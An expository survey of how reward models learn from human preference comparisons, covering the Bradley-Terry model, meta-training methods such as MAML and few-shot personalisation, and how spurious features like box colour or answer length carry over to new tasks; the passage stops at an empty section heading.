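# Spurious features that reward models carry from training tasks to new tasks

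## How reward models learn from preferences

A reward model is a learned function that gives a behaviour or response a numerical score meant to reflect human preference. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a higher score, and a reward model supplies that score when nobody can write a formula for it. To produce the training data, people compare two behaviours, or two responses to the same request, and mark the better one. Roboticists use reward models to teach robots skills, and AI companies use them to shape how chatbots answer. Some reward models are meta-trained, which means they train on many tasks or users so that they can adapt to a new one from a handful of comparisons. Such a model may carry over a spurious feature, which correlated with people's preferences in the training tasks but does not cause them in the new task.

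Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. An engineer wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to store toys. In each comparison, the arm takes a large red box in one clip and a small blue one in the other, and the annotator always chooses the clip with the large box. A reward model that scores size fits these labels perfectly, but so does one that scores redness. Nobody would notice the difference until a large blue box appeared next to a small red one, and the model that scores redness favoured the small box.

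### Why engineers use preferences

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase its expected reward, which works well in a game that already keeps score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is much less clear how to write a formula for the reward, since the formula would have to work from the robot's sensor readings.

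*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) explains why it is hard to design a reward even for a seemingly simple task like opening a door. If the reward arrives only once the door is open, the robot has very little to learn from along the way. A more informative reward has to combine the door's angle, the hand's distance from the handle and other quantities into one number, and robots often find ways to increase that number without doing what the designer meant. Demonstrations avoid the formula, but a person cannot easily demonstrate a movement for a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Having a person score everything the robot does would take too much time, because training can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

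Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on a small number of human judgments and used its scores to train a policy. They asked annotators to compare pairs of clips because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and annotators took three to five seconds per comparison on average. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, it taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which the researchers had no reward formula.

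The same procedure applies to language models, where the policy is the language model itself and its behaviour is a written response to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers first train the language model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on comparisons between responses. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its last internal state into a single number.

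Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity that the final step maximises, for a given prompt, as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{0}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response drawn from the policy $\pi$, and $r$ the reward model. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Human judgment enters only through $r$, so if $r$ rewards redness or a confident tone, the optimiser has no other information about what people wanted.

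### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from labels to scores, a reward model needs an assumption about how the two are connected. Nearly all the work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ at

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

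Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For a language model, $r(A)$ is the score of a whole response. For a robot, $A$ is a trajectory segment (a short run of observations and actions), and $r(A)$ is the sum of the rewards at each step. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

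Suppose the reward model gives the clip with the large red box a reward of 2 and the clip with the small blue box a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)=1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that the annotator will choose the clip with the large red box about 73% of the time.

Training compares this prediction with the label. With $y=1$ if the annotator preferred $A$ and $y=0$ if the annotator preferred $B$, the cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

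$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[\,y\log P(A\succ B)+(1-y)\log\big(1-P(A\succ B)\big)\big].$$

The loss is $-\log 0.73\approx 0.31$ if the annotator chose the large red box, and $-\log 0.27\approx 1.31$ if they chose the small blue one. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which here means widening the gap. At a gap of 4, the predicted probability is 0.98 and the loss is about 0.02. When every label agrees, as in the red-box data, widening the gap always lowers the loss a little further. Christiano and colleagues limited this widening by penalising large parameters and by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes however obvious the choice.

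The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. Adding a constant to both rewards does no harm when the reward model ranks two responses to one prompt, but it can matter for a robot. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in tasks of variable length, such as those that end on success, two reward functions that differ by a constant can have different best policies while predicting identical preferences. For example, a robot that loses one point per step until it reaches its goal should hurry. If two points are added to every step, the robot gains one point per step until it arrives, so it should delay. Comparing two clips of equal length would not reveal this change, because both totals rise by the same amount.

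### What a comparison leaves open

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses this to derive a lower bound. For $n$ objects described by $d$ dimensions, the number of possible rankings grows like $n^{2d}$, so any method that must be able to recover an arbitrary one of them needs on the order of $2d\log_2 n$ comparisons. Once a model can predict the answer to a comparison with near certainty, the answer adds almost no information. After a hundred comparisons of a large red box with a small blue one, for example, the model learns almost nothing from another.

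A feature is any property of a behaviour or response that the reward model can compute from its input, such as the size or colour of a box, the speed of the gripper, or the length of an answer. When two features always occur together in the training comparisons, those comparisons alone can't determine how much each contributes to the reward. Let the reward be 1, plus a weight $w_{\text{size}}$ if the arm takes the large box, plus a weight $w_{\text{red}}$ if it takes a red one. In the training comparisons the preferred box is always both large and red, so the reward gap is always $w_{\text{size}}+w_{\text{red}}$. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore give the same gap, preference probability and loss. If the colours are swapped, the gap between the large blue box and the small red one is $w_{\text{size}}-w_{\text{red}}$, which differs between pairs of weights that gave the same gap in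 training.

| Weights (size, red) | Probability of preferring the large box, training colours | Probability of preferring the large box, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

More data of the same kind would not help, because every further comparison constrains the same sum. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which reward functions remain compatible with the data even when the data are unlimited. It shows that comparisons can reveal more about the reward than the red-box case suggests. If annotators repeatedly compared every pair of possible trajectory segments, of every length, and made errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the comparisons would determine the reward of every transition (a step from one state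 to the next) that is possible in that environment.

That condition is very demanding, but it shows that the ambiguity about the boxes comes from the narrow choice of pairs, since other comparisons could have resolved it. A single pair with a large blue box and a small red one would have distinguished the candidates in the table, at least if the annotator answered it correctly. However, even ideal data don't constrain the reward on transitions that are impossible in the training environment, and some of those may be possible in another environment. The model's architecture and training method determine what reward it gives them there.

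### New tasks and shifted data

The harm from this ambiguity depends on which task the reward model is used for next. Hejna and Sadigh define a task as a decision problem with its own true reward. Tasks in a family share the same possible states and actions but differ in their rewards, and sometimes in how the world responds to an action. For a robot arm, opening a window and opening a drawer are two tasks. For a language model, answering a user who wants short answers and answering one who wants long answers can also count as two tasks, because the two users may give the same pair of responses opposite labels.

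Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Hwang and colleagues measured its effect in simulation. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was red in every training comparison. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on camera images ranked 83% of held-out pairs correctly when the colours matched those in training, and 17% when the colours were swapped. Guessing would have scored 50%. A version that received the state of the scene instead of images fell from 98% to 54%.

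Training a policy can itself cause the shift, because the policy begins to produce behaviour that nobody had compared when the reward model was fitted. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, so they recommend collecting human feedback throughout training.

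### Accuracy and the quality of the policy

The figures of 83% and 17% are accuracies. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred item gets the higher reward. It is easy to compute because it needs only labels. However, the engineer ultimately cares about the optimised policy, and accuracy predicts how good that policy will be less well than one might expect.

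Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same language model after flipping different shares of the training labels. They treated each reward model in turn as the true human preference, and measured how far a policy trained on one of the other nine fell short of a policy trained on that model. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 with best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and 0.61 with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models of similar accuracy still led to policies of quite different quality.

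These reward models all had the same origin and differed in how noisy their labels were. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with a more varied set of 13 reward models, whose benchmark scores ranged widely. They again used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. It was still below 0.4 after they adjusted the accuracy measure to discount errors that are harmless according to their theory.

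Accuracy measures whether a reward model ranks responses correctly and ignores the size of the gaps between their rewards. A reward model that gives 2.00 to the better response and 1.99 to the worse one has ranked them correctly, but such a small gap provides almost no signal for the optimiser. Razin and colleagues prove that when a policy's likely responses have similar rewards, the policy improves slowly, however accurate the ranking. A less accurate reward model with larger gaps can therefore train the policy faster.

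Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards for responses the policy is very unlikely to produce have a negligible effect on training. Similarly, in a storeroom where every large box is red, an arm trained to seek redness will do its job, although its reward model would fail badly on a test with the colours swapped. But if the arm is moved to a storeroom where the large boxes are blue, the reward model will send it to the small ones, even if it scored perfectly on the original comparisons.

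## Training a reward model on many tasks so that it adapts to a new one

Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each simulated robotics task. That is a lot to ask of someone who wants to teach a robot one new skill, and far more than a chatbot user would answer. Meta-training is meant to lower this number by using comparisons from other tasks. For example, comparisons from opening windows and drawers could help a reward model learn about opening doors.

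Pooling comparisons from all tasks works badly when the tasks conflict. If half the users prefer longer answers and half prefer shorter ones, a single reward model fitted to everyone learns to ignore length, which suits neither group. Meta-training keeps the tasks separate and trains a model to fit each one well after seeing a little of its data. Methods differ in which part of the model stores what was learned from earlier tasks, and this determines what a new user's comparisons can still change.

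### A starting point for gradient descent

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, uses earlier tasks to find initial parameters from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps of gradient descent. Gradient descent repeatedly moves a model's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, normally starting from random values.

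To do this, MAML rehearses adaptation on the training tasks. It takes two sets of comparisons from each task $i$: a support set $S_i$, which it uses to adapt the model, and a query set $Q_i$, which it uses to judge the adapted model. Let $\psi$ be the initial parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ the cross-entropy loss from the Bradley-Terry model. The inner update adapts the reward model to one task:

$$\psi_i=\psi-\alpha\nabla_{\psi}\mathcal{L}(\psi,S_i).$$

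The outer update then changes the starting point so that the adapted models do better on their query sets:

$$\psi\leftarrow\psi-\beta\nabla_{\psi}\sum_i\mathcal{L}(\psi_i,Q_i).$$

The step sizes are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Since $\psi_i$ depends on $\psi$, computing the outer gradient requires differentiating through the inner update, which takes more computation than ordinary training. MAML uses the adapted parameters $\psi_i$ only to compute this gradient and then discards them.

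A small example shows what the outer update can learn that pooled training can't. Suppose the reward for an answer is $w\,c\,\ell$, where $\ell$ is its length, $w$ is a weight that the inner update changes, and $c$ is a scale that only the outer update changes. Let $w=0$ at the start and $\alpha=1$. A user picks the longer of two answers that differ by one unit of length. The inner update moves $w$ to $0.5c$, so the reward gap on the next such pair is $0.5c^2$. The model then predicts the user's choice with probability 0.62 if $c=1$ and 0.99 if $c=3$. For a user who prefers short answers, $w$ moves to $-0.5c$ and the prediction improves by the same amount. The outer update therefore raises $c$, until one comparison is nearly enough to tell which kind of user it is. Pooled training would have kept $w$ at zero, so changing $c$ would have had no effect.

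Hejna and Sadigh applied MAML to comparisons of robot behaviour. They meta-trained on ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each task had 25 variations with objects in different positions, and each variation supplied 6,000 comparisons. They used the simulator's true reward to label all 1.5 million comparisons without human labellers. The support and query sets contained 32 comparisons each.

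When the robot starts a new task, the reward model and the policy learn together. Every 5,000 steps, the system collects between 8 and 20 new comparisons. After the first round, it chooses the pairs of clips on which three copies of the reward model disagree most. It then resets the reward model to its meta-trained parameters and adapts it again to all the comparisons collected so far, taking up to 40 gradient steps. If the model still predicts fewer than 95% of the labels correctly, the system switches to ordinary training.

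Adaptation can change every parameter here, so in principle it can reach any reward function that the network can represent. But it takes only a few small steps, so the parameters stay close to their starting values.

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six Meta-World tasks that they had left out of meta-training. They compared it with PEBBLE, a 2021 method that learns each task without earlier data, and gave both methods a twentieth of the maximum number of comparisons that PEBBLE's developers had used. This allowed 200 comparisons for closing a window or a door, and 2,500 for the most demanding task, sweeping an object into a hole. On every task except Button Press, the policy ended up as good as one trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned no useful policy from so few comparisons. The twentyfold reduction leaves out the 1.5 million comparisons used for meta-training, which were easy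 to generate in a simulator but would be very expensive to collect from people.

A version without the resets, which began with the meta-trained parameters and then continued with ordinary training, usually did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method. Hejna and Sadigh explain that the reward function that best fits the comparisons shifts as new ones arrive. Adapting afresh each time uses all the comparisons from a starting point designed for adaptation.

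People make mistakes and cannot answer some questions. The pairs of clips that cause the most disagreement between copies of the reward model often look identical to a person, so the researchers added a skip button and more randomly chosen pairs. One expert user then taught the system four tasks with 36 to 100 comparisons each. PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window but made real progress on closing the door, probably because slamming the arm into the door is enough. The meta-trained reward model gave higher reward to grasping the handle first, which this task did not require. But this tendency to approach objects also made the clips easier to tell apart, and in the Meta-World tasks the user skipped fewer questions and answered more accurately than with PEBBLE. In a separate test with four users, performance dropped only when a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than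 75% of the time.

The last test used a real Franka Panda arm, with policies trained in simulation. When reaching for a point in space, the arm stopped on average 6.1 and 5.6 cm from the two targets, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm for PEBBLE. When the arm pushed a block, the block ended up on average 18.8 and 5.6 cm away, compared with 28.0 and 17.3 cm. The averages for both methods exceeded the researchers' thresholds for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

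Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that the hardest tasks still need more comparisons than they would like, and that meta-training can keep the reward model too close to what it learned before, as happened with the door. They also expect training from scratch to work better than adaptation when a new task is very different from the training tasks.

### A prior over rewards

Sharing rewards across tasks began in inverse reinforcement learning, before it was used with comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task. Many reward functions can explain the same few demonstrations, just as different weights on size and redness can explain the same choices between boxes. A prior is an assumption about which reward functions are plausible before any data arrive, and it helps to choose among them. By 2011, researchers had used a shared prior across several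 tasks, but the computations were fast enough only for small problems.

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a much cheaper version. They fitted reward weights $\theta_i$ to each task's demonstrations $D_i$, and penalised the weights for moving away from the average over all tasks, $\bar\theta$. The quantity to minimise is

$$-\log P(D_i\mid\theta_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert^2.$$

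Adaptation can change every weight, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the average. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

Gleave and Habryka tested this on a nine-by-nine grid with dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Three tasks gave the same reward for dirt, grass and lava, but differed on gold and silver. With 1,000 demonstrations of each of two tasks, the method found a nearly optimal policy for the third after only two demonstrations of it, in all five runs. An algorithm trained only on the new task needed at least 50, even in its best run. Without any demonstrations of the new task, the method failed on two of the three tasks. Results were best with $\lambda$ at 0.1 and varied widely between runs at 0.01 and 1. They suspect that the strongest penalty made the learned reward depend too much on the demonstrations from the other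 tasks.

A penalty on parameters makes less sense for a neural network, where a small change in one parameter can alter the reward far more than a large change in another. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) uses MAML instead. Its model assumes that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The Bradley-Terry model applies the same rule to a choice between two alternatives, so the method needs little change to learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations.

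They also explain why a starting point can act as a prior. For a linear model with a quadratic loss, taking a few gradient steps from $\theta$ gives the same answer as finding the most probable parameters under a Gaussian prior centred on $\theta$. The width of the prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss, with more steps giving a weaker prior. This is only a rough approximation for deep networks, but it shows that MAML is also biased towards reward functions close to the one it starts from, even though its formula has no penalty.

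Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulated houses, where a system had to walk to an object or carry it to another room. They meta-trained it on 1,004 tasks. With five demonstrations of a new task in a familiar house, policies optimised for the adapted reward succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 65% for rewards learned from scratch. Before adaptation the success rate was 21%, so most of the success depended on the new demonstrations. In houses absent from the training data, the method succeeded 83% of the time and learning from scratch 77%. The benefit shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. In a simpler navigation game, learning from scratch caught up at about 20 demonstrations. The benefit also depended on how the earlier data were used, since ordinary pre-training on the average of all tasks did worse than no pre-training.

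### Treating each user as a task

People who use chatbots differ in what they want, and each gives little feedback. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, treat each user as a task and restrict adaptation much more tightly than MAML does in robotics. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, gives user $i$ the reward

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. All users share the base functions $\phi_k$, each of which gives a response a score of its own. The weights $w_{i,k}$ belong to the user. The inner update changes only the weights, starting from a shared initial value $w_0$, while the outer update improves both $w_0$ and the base functions.

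In the main experiments $K$ is 2, so a new user's comparisons change only two weights. If both weights double, the reward gaps double but every pair of responses keeps its order. The ranking therefore depends only on the ratio of the weights and their signs. A handful of comparisons is enough to estimate two weights, which protects against overfitting. But if neither base function responds to something the new user cares about, such as whether an answer gives sources, no number of comparisons from that user will make the reward depend on it.

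In the tests, accuracy rose slightly when the number of base functions increased from one to two, then stayed about the same as more were added. This could mean that people's preferences in these datasets vary in only a few ways, or that the datasets have too few comparisons per user to detect other variation.

Ordinary MAML adds up the query losses of all users, so the outer update can serve the majority well and neglect people with unusual tastes. Cai and colleagues give more weight to users for whom the adapted model still predicts badly. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the query loss of user $i$ after adaptation, the outer update minimises

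$$\sum_i\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_i-\tau}{\gamma}\right)\mathcal{L}_i.$$

The threshold $\tau$ separates the hardest users in each batch from the rest, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. The researchers counted half the users as hard and set $\gamma$ to 0.5, so a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below gets 0.27. Counting only the hardest tenth as hard lowered overall accuracy and did not help the hardest users, possibly because users who answer inconsistently also have high losses, and the formula gives them the same extra weight as users with unusual tastes.

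The tests used two datasets of human preferences. PRISM contains conversations between 1,287 people and language models, with about six conversations per person. In the other dataset, 40 people compared summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers meta-trained on half the users and then adapted the model to each of the others. Most of the methods built on an existing reward model called Skywork, although the best competing method on PRISM started from a general language model, Llama 3.1. The table gives accuracy on users who were not in meta-training.

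| Reward model | PRISM | Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training user |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Best rival personalised method | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older Skywork version | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer Skywork version | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The gains are consistent but small. The rival methods mostly used the older Skywork version, so the fairest comparison is with the third row, where Meta Reward Modeling leads by 0.4 percentage points on both datasets. On PRISM, training each user's weights separately instead of meta-learning them lowered accuracy from 64.9% to 63.1%. This was worse than using one model for everyone, because each person had too little data for personalisation to help without a good starting point.

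The special weighting for hard users had a smaller effect. For the tenth of new PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, it raised accuracy from 37.2% to 37.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of that shortfall is probably bad luck, since the group was selected for its low scores and each person supplies few test comparisons. Cai and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not train a language model on the adapted rewards. Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies, so it is hard to know whether users would notice a gain of this size. Cai and colleagues also warn that rewards learned from a small amount of narrow feedback could favour shortcuts over what the user really wants.

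### Comparisons in the prompt

A large language model can often follow the pattern of a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to personalise answers. The method, Few-Shot Preference Optimization, puts a user's earlier comparisons into the prompt, followed by a new question. For example, if the user preferred a quiet birthday dinner with friends to a big rooftop party, the model may suggest photography as a new hobby.

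This method has no separate reward model. The language model itself supplies the score, through the formula

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ contains the user's earlier comparisons as well as the new question, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of it from before this stage of training. The constant $\beta$, which is unrelated to MAML's step size, sets the scale of the reward. A response gets a high reward if training has made it more likely. During meta-training, the researchers repeatedly picked a user, put some of that user's comparisons into the prompt and trained the model on held-out comparisons from the same user. The comparisons in the prompt serve as the support set and the held-out ones as the query set, but there is no inner gradient step.

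After meta-training, the parameters are fixed, and a new user's comparisons affect only the model's internal computations as it reads the prompt. The model can adapt more flexibly than two weights allow because it can combine the comparisons in complicated ways, but it learns how to interpret them entirely from training. Singh and colleagues point out that $N$ comparisons provide $N$ bits about the user. Eight comparisons can distinguish at most 256 kinds of person, so anything more specific that the model infers has to come from patterns among its training users.

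The choice of training users therefore matters a great deal. The researchers could not find a suitable large collection of real preferences, so they generated more than a million comparisons with language models. One part of the data varied in the tone and length of reviews, and another in how much education an explanation assumed. The researchers created the largest group of users, 1,500 invented people, by combining age, gender and region. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between pairs of responses on behalf of each person.

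Artificial users can easily be too uniform or too vague. When the researchers asked one model for several answers to the same question, the answers had an average similarity of 0.94 or more, where 1 means identical. Asking several models to answer from different points of view lowered this to 0.71. Vague descriptions led to inconsistent preferences. For example, a user with no stated diet might prefer vegan cakes in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. GPT-4o filled such gaps by picking an answer at random and adding it to the description, so that later labels would agree with it. Uncertainty about the labels fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The researchers also removed labels that changed when the two responses swapped places, and regenerated data when users disagreed with one another too much. They wanted enough consistent structure across users to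 rule out shortcuts that would fail on new people.

Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, and asked GPT-4o to judge its answers on behalf of invented users not seen in training. With eight comparisons in the prompt, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 82.6% of the time. A model trained on the same kind of data without personalisation scored 72.4%, so part of the improvement did not depend on personalisation. The personalised model scored 72.1% with four comparisons and 65.7% with one. On these figures, it overtook the non-personalised model somewhere between four and eight comparisons.

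Results improved further, to 90.3%, when the model first wrote a description of the user and then used it to answer. The original model scored 90.9% when given the true description, so this was almost as good. The model's descriptions are still guesses. In one example, the user is a 53-year-old travel writer who loves spontaneous adventures and values financial security, but the model isn't told this. From choices such as eco-friendly home improvements, it described a nature-loving person who cares about sustainability, and it recommended community gardens and tree planting. Those suggestions may well have suited her, but her true description doesn't mention nature.

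The method also worked with real people. Fifty participants first answered a set of comparisons, then chose between personalised and ordinary answers to 11 further questions. They preferred the personalised answer in 68.2% of comparisons with the original model, and in 72.3% of comparisons with a model trained to imitate varied answers from the same data. This is stronger evidence than an accuracy score, because people judged text that the model wrote. But the setting was favourable, because the questions mostly asked for recommendations and the researchers matched the answers' length, format and number of viewpoints.

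Singh and colleagues report a much larger gain on PRISM, where their personalised model correctly predicted 82.8% of held-out preferences, compared with 61.7% for a version without personalisation. Cai and colleagues found hardly any benefit from several other personalised methods on the same dataset. It's difficult to tell how much of the difference comes from the method, because the two teams used different models and test procedures, and Singh and colleagues describe theirs only briefly.

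### The assumption that the new task is similar

All of these methods use the average loss over the training tasks to measure success in meta-training. That average is a good guide to performance on a new task only if the new task comes from the same source. Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that training and test tasks come from a single probability distribution $p(\mathcal{T})$, and Hejna and Sadigh define their problem in the same way. Gleave and Habryka assume that most tasks have reward weights near a common average.

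In most of these experiments, the new task resembles the training tasks. Hejna and Sadigh also tested a simulated cheetah that had to learn to run at 1.5 metres per second after meta-training on ten other speeds. Their method needed only about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE did worse even with 1,000. But the training speeds included every step of 0.25 metres per second from 0.25 to 2.75, except 1.5. Cai and colleagues divided each collection of users at random, which makes the new users similar to the old ones on average. Singh and colleagues made a larger change by training on invented users and testing on real ones, but they recruited people across the same genders and continents they had used to create the invented users. Xu and colleagues tested in unfamiliar houses, which was also a real change, though objects such as beds and cups still looked much as they had in training.

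Two tasks can look very similar but differ in which features correlate with good behaviour. If the large boxes are red in every training storeroom, the support and query sets share that pattern, and a reward model that relies on redness passes the query test every time. The few comparisons from a new storeroom with large blue boxes would then have to override what the model learned from all the earlier ones.

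## What makes a reward feature spurious

A feature is spurious if it predicts people's preferences in the data but does not cause them in the task at hand. It is causal if changing it alone changes what people prefer in that task. In the storeroom with the large blue boxes, an engineer could test for this by changing the boxes' colour and size separately. If the annotator prefers the clip with the large box whatever colour it is painted, redness does not cause the preference. If the annotator's choice changes when the engineer swaps the large box for a small one of the same colour, size does cause it.

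### Changing one feature and nothing else

To write this down, split a behaviour $A$ into the feature $z$ and everything else about it, $v$. The feature is causal in task $t$ if, for some $v$ and some alternative $B$, there are two values $z_1$ and $z_2$ such that

$$P_t(A\succ B\mid \mathrm{do}(z=z_1),v)\neq P_t(A\succ B\mid \mathrm{do}(z=z_2),v).$$

The term $\mathrm{do}(z=z_1)$ means that someone sets the feature to $z_1$, as the engineer does with paint, rather than observing that it has that value. In the red-box comparisons, the observed colour predicts the label perfectly, but setting the colour does not change the label.

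Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply the same idea to chatbots. They imagine that each person has a label for every possible prompt and pair of responses, but a dataset contains only the labels for pairs that each person saw. To predict the missing labels, they assume, among other things, that the people who judge one kind of response do not differ systematically from those who judge another. They also assume overlap, which means that every combination of the relevant features sometimes occurs. The red-box comparisons lack overlap because they never include a large blue box.

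An engineer can run the same test on a reward model far more easily than on a person. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) gave a learned reward function hand-made pictures of a small grid in which a player has to reach a goal. When they deleted the goal, the function returned nearly the full reward, as if the player had just reached it. A reward model is causally confused when its score changes with a feature that makes no difference to the person.

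Both tests are harder to apply to text. A box is easy to repaint, but *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into the response it would have been at length 50.

### How a label comes about

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) represents the process behind a preference label as a causal graph. The causal features of each of the two behaviours being compared affect its true reward, and the two true rewards affect the label, as do human error and bias. Nuisance features, such as the colour of a box, do not affect the reward, but they can correlate with the causal features because both have a common source or because of how someone collected the data. For example, a manufacturer might paint all its large boxes red. In another version of the graph, the reward also depends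 on features that the model cannot observe. If the annotator cares about sturdiness and the camera can't show it, the model can only use whatever correlates with it.

The common source can also be the user. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and so receive answers full of jargon. Because of their work, they also prefer detailed answers. Expertise therefore affects both which answers appear in the data and which ones are preferred, and a reward model trained without information about the users may learn to favor jargon for everyone.

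Bias in the labels can turn a reward model into a detector for one feature. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) shows this for reward models that judge steps of reasoning. Let $X$ be the reasoning, $Y=1$ a label of "correct", and $Z=1$ the presence of some feature of the wording that influences both. The model learns

$$P(Y=1\mid X)=\sum_{z\in\{0,1\}}P(Y=1\mid X,Z=z)\,P(Z=z\mid X).$$

If annotators mark nearly everything with the feature as correct and nearly everything without it as wrong, the sum is close to $P(Z=1\mid X)$. The model then predicts whether the feature is present, regardless of whether the reasoning is logical.

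This case complicates the definition because the wording is a cause of the label, since changing it alone would change the label, yet it doesn't affect whether the reasoning is correct. "What people prefer" therefore has to mean what they want from the task, and labels are only evidence of that.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) assume that the link from causal features to the true reward would stay the same if a different labeller or answer generator repeated the whole process, whereas the correlations of spurious features might change. This assumption is reasonable for one task with a fixed standard, such as factual accuracy, but the link from a feature to the reward can change between tasks.

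### Four cases

| Case | Training data | Where the model is used next | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious within one task | Correlates with preferences but has no effect | Same task, but the correlation changes | The large box is red, then someone swaps the colours |
| Correlation that ends | Correlates with preferences in every training task but has no effect | New task without the correlation | Large boxes are red in every training storeroom and blue in the new one |
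| Cause that drops out | Affects preferences | New task where it has no effect | Avoiding a wall, when the new task has no wall |
| Cause that reverses | Affects preferences | New task where it has the opposite effect | Training users want long answers and the new user wants short ones |

A feature that is spurious within one task can do harm even without meta-training. Data from other tasks may even show that the feature is spurious, for example if the large boxes in those tasks come in other colours. But if the correlation holds in every training task, even a test on a held-out training task will not show that the feature is spurious.

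A feature is a task confounder when the cause that made it worth rewarding in training is absent from the new task. For example, a robot near a wall should avoid it, so the reward model correctly rewards movements that avoid the wall in training. The reward is wrong if the model still gives it for the same movements in a task without the wall.

A feature whose effect on preference reverses in the new task does not fit the definition of a spurious feature. Length still affects what the new user prefers, but the reward model gives it the wrong sign. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Removing colour from the model's input would fix the storeroom problem, but a model that ignored length could not learn that the new user wants short answers.

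### Length, brake lights and walls

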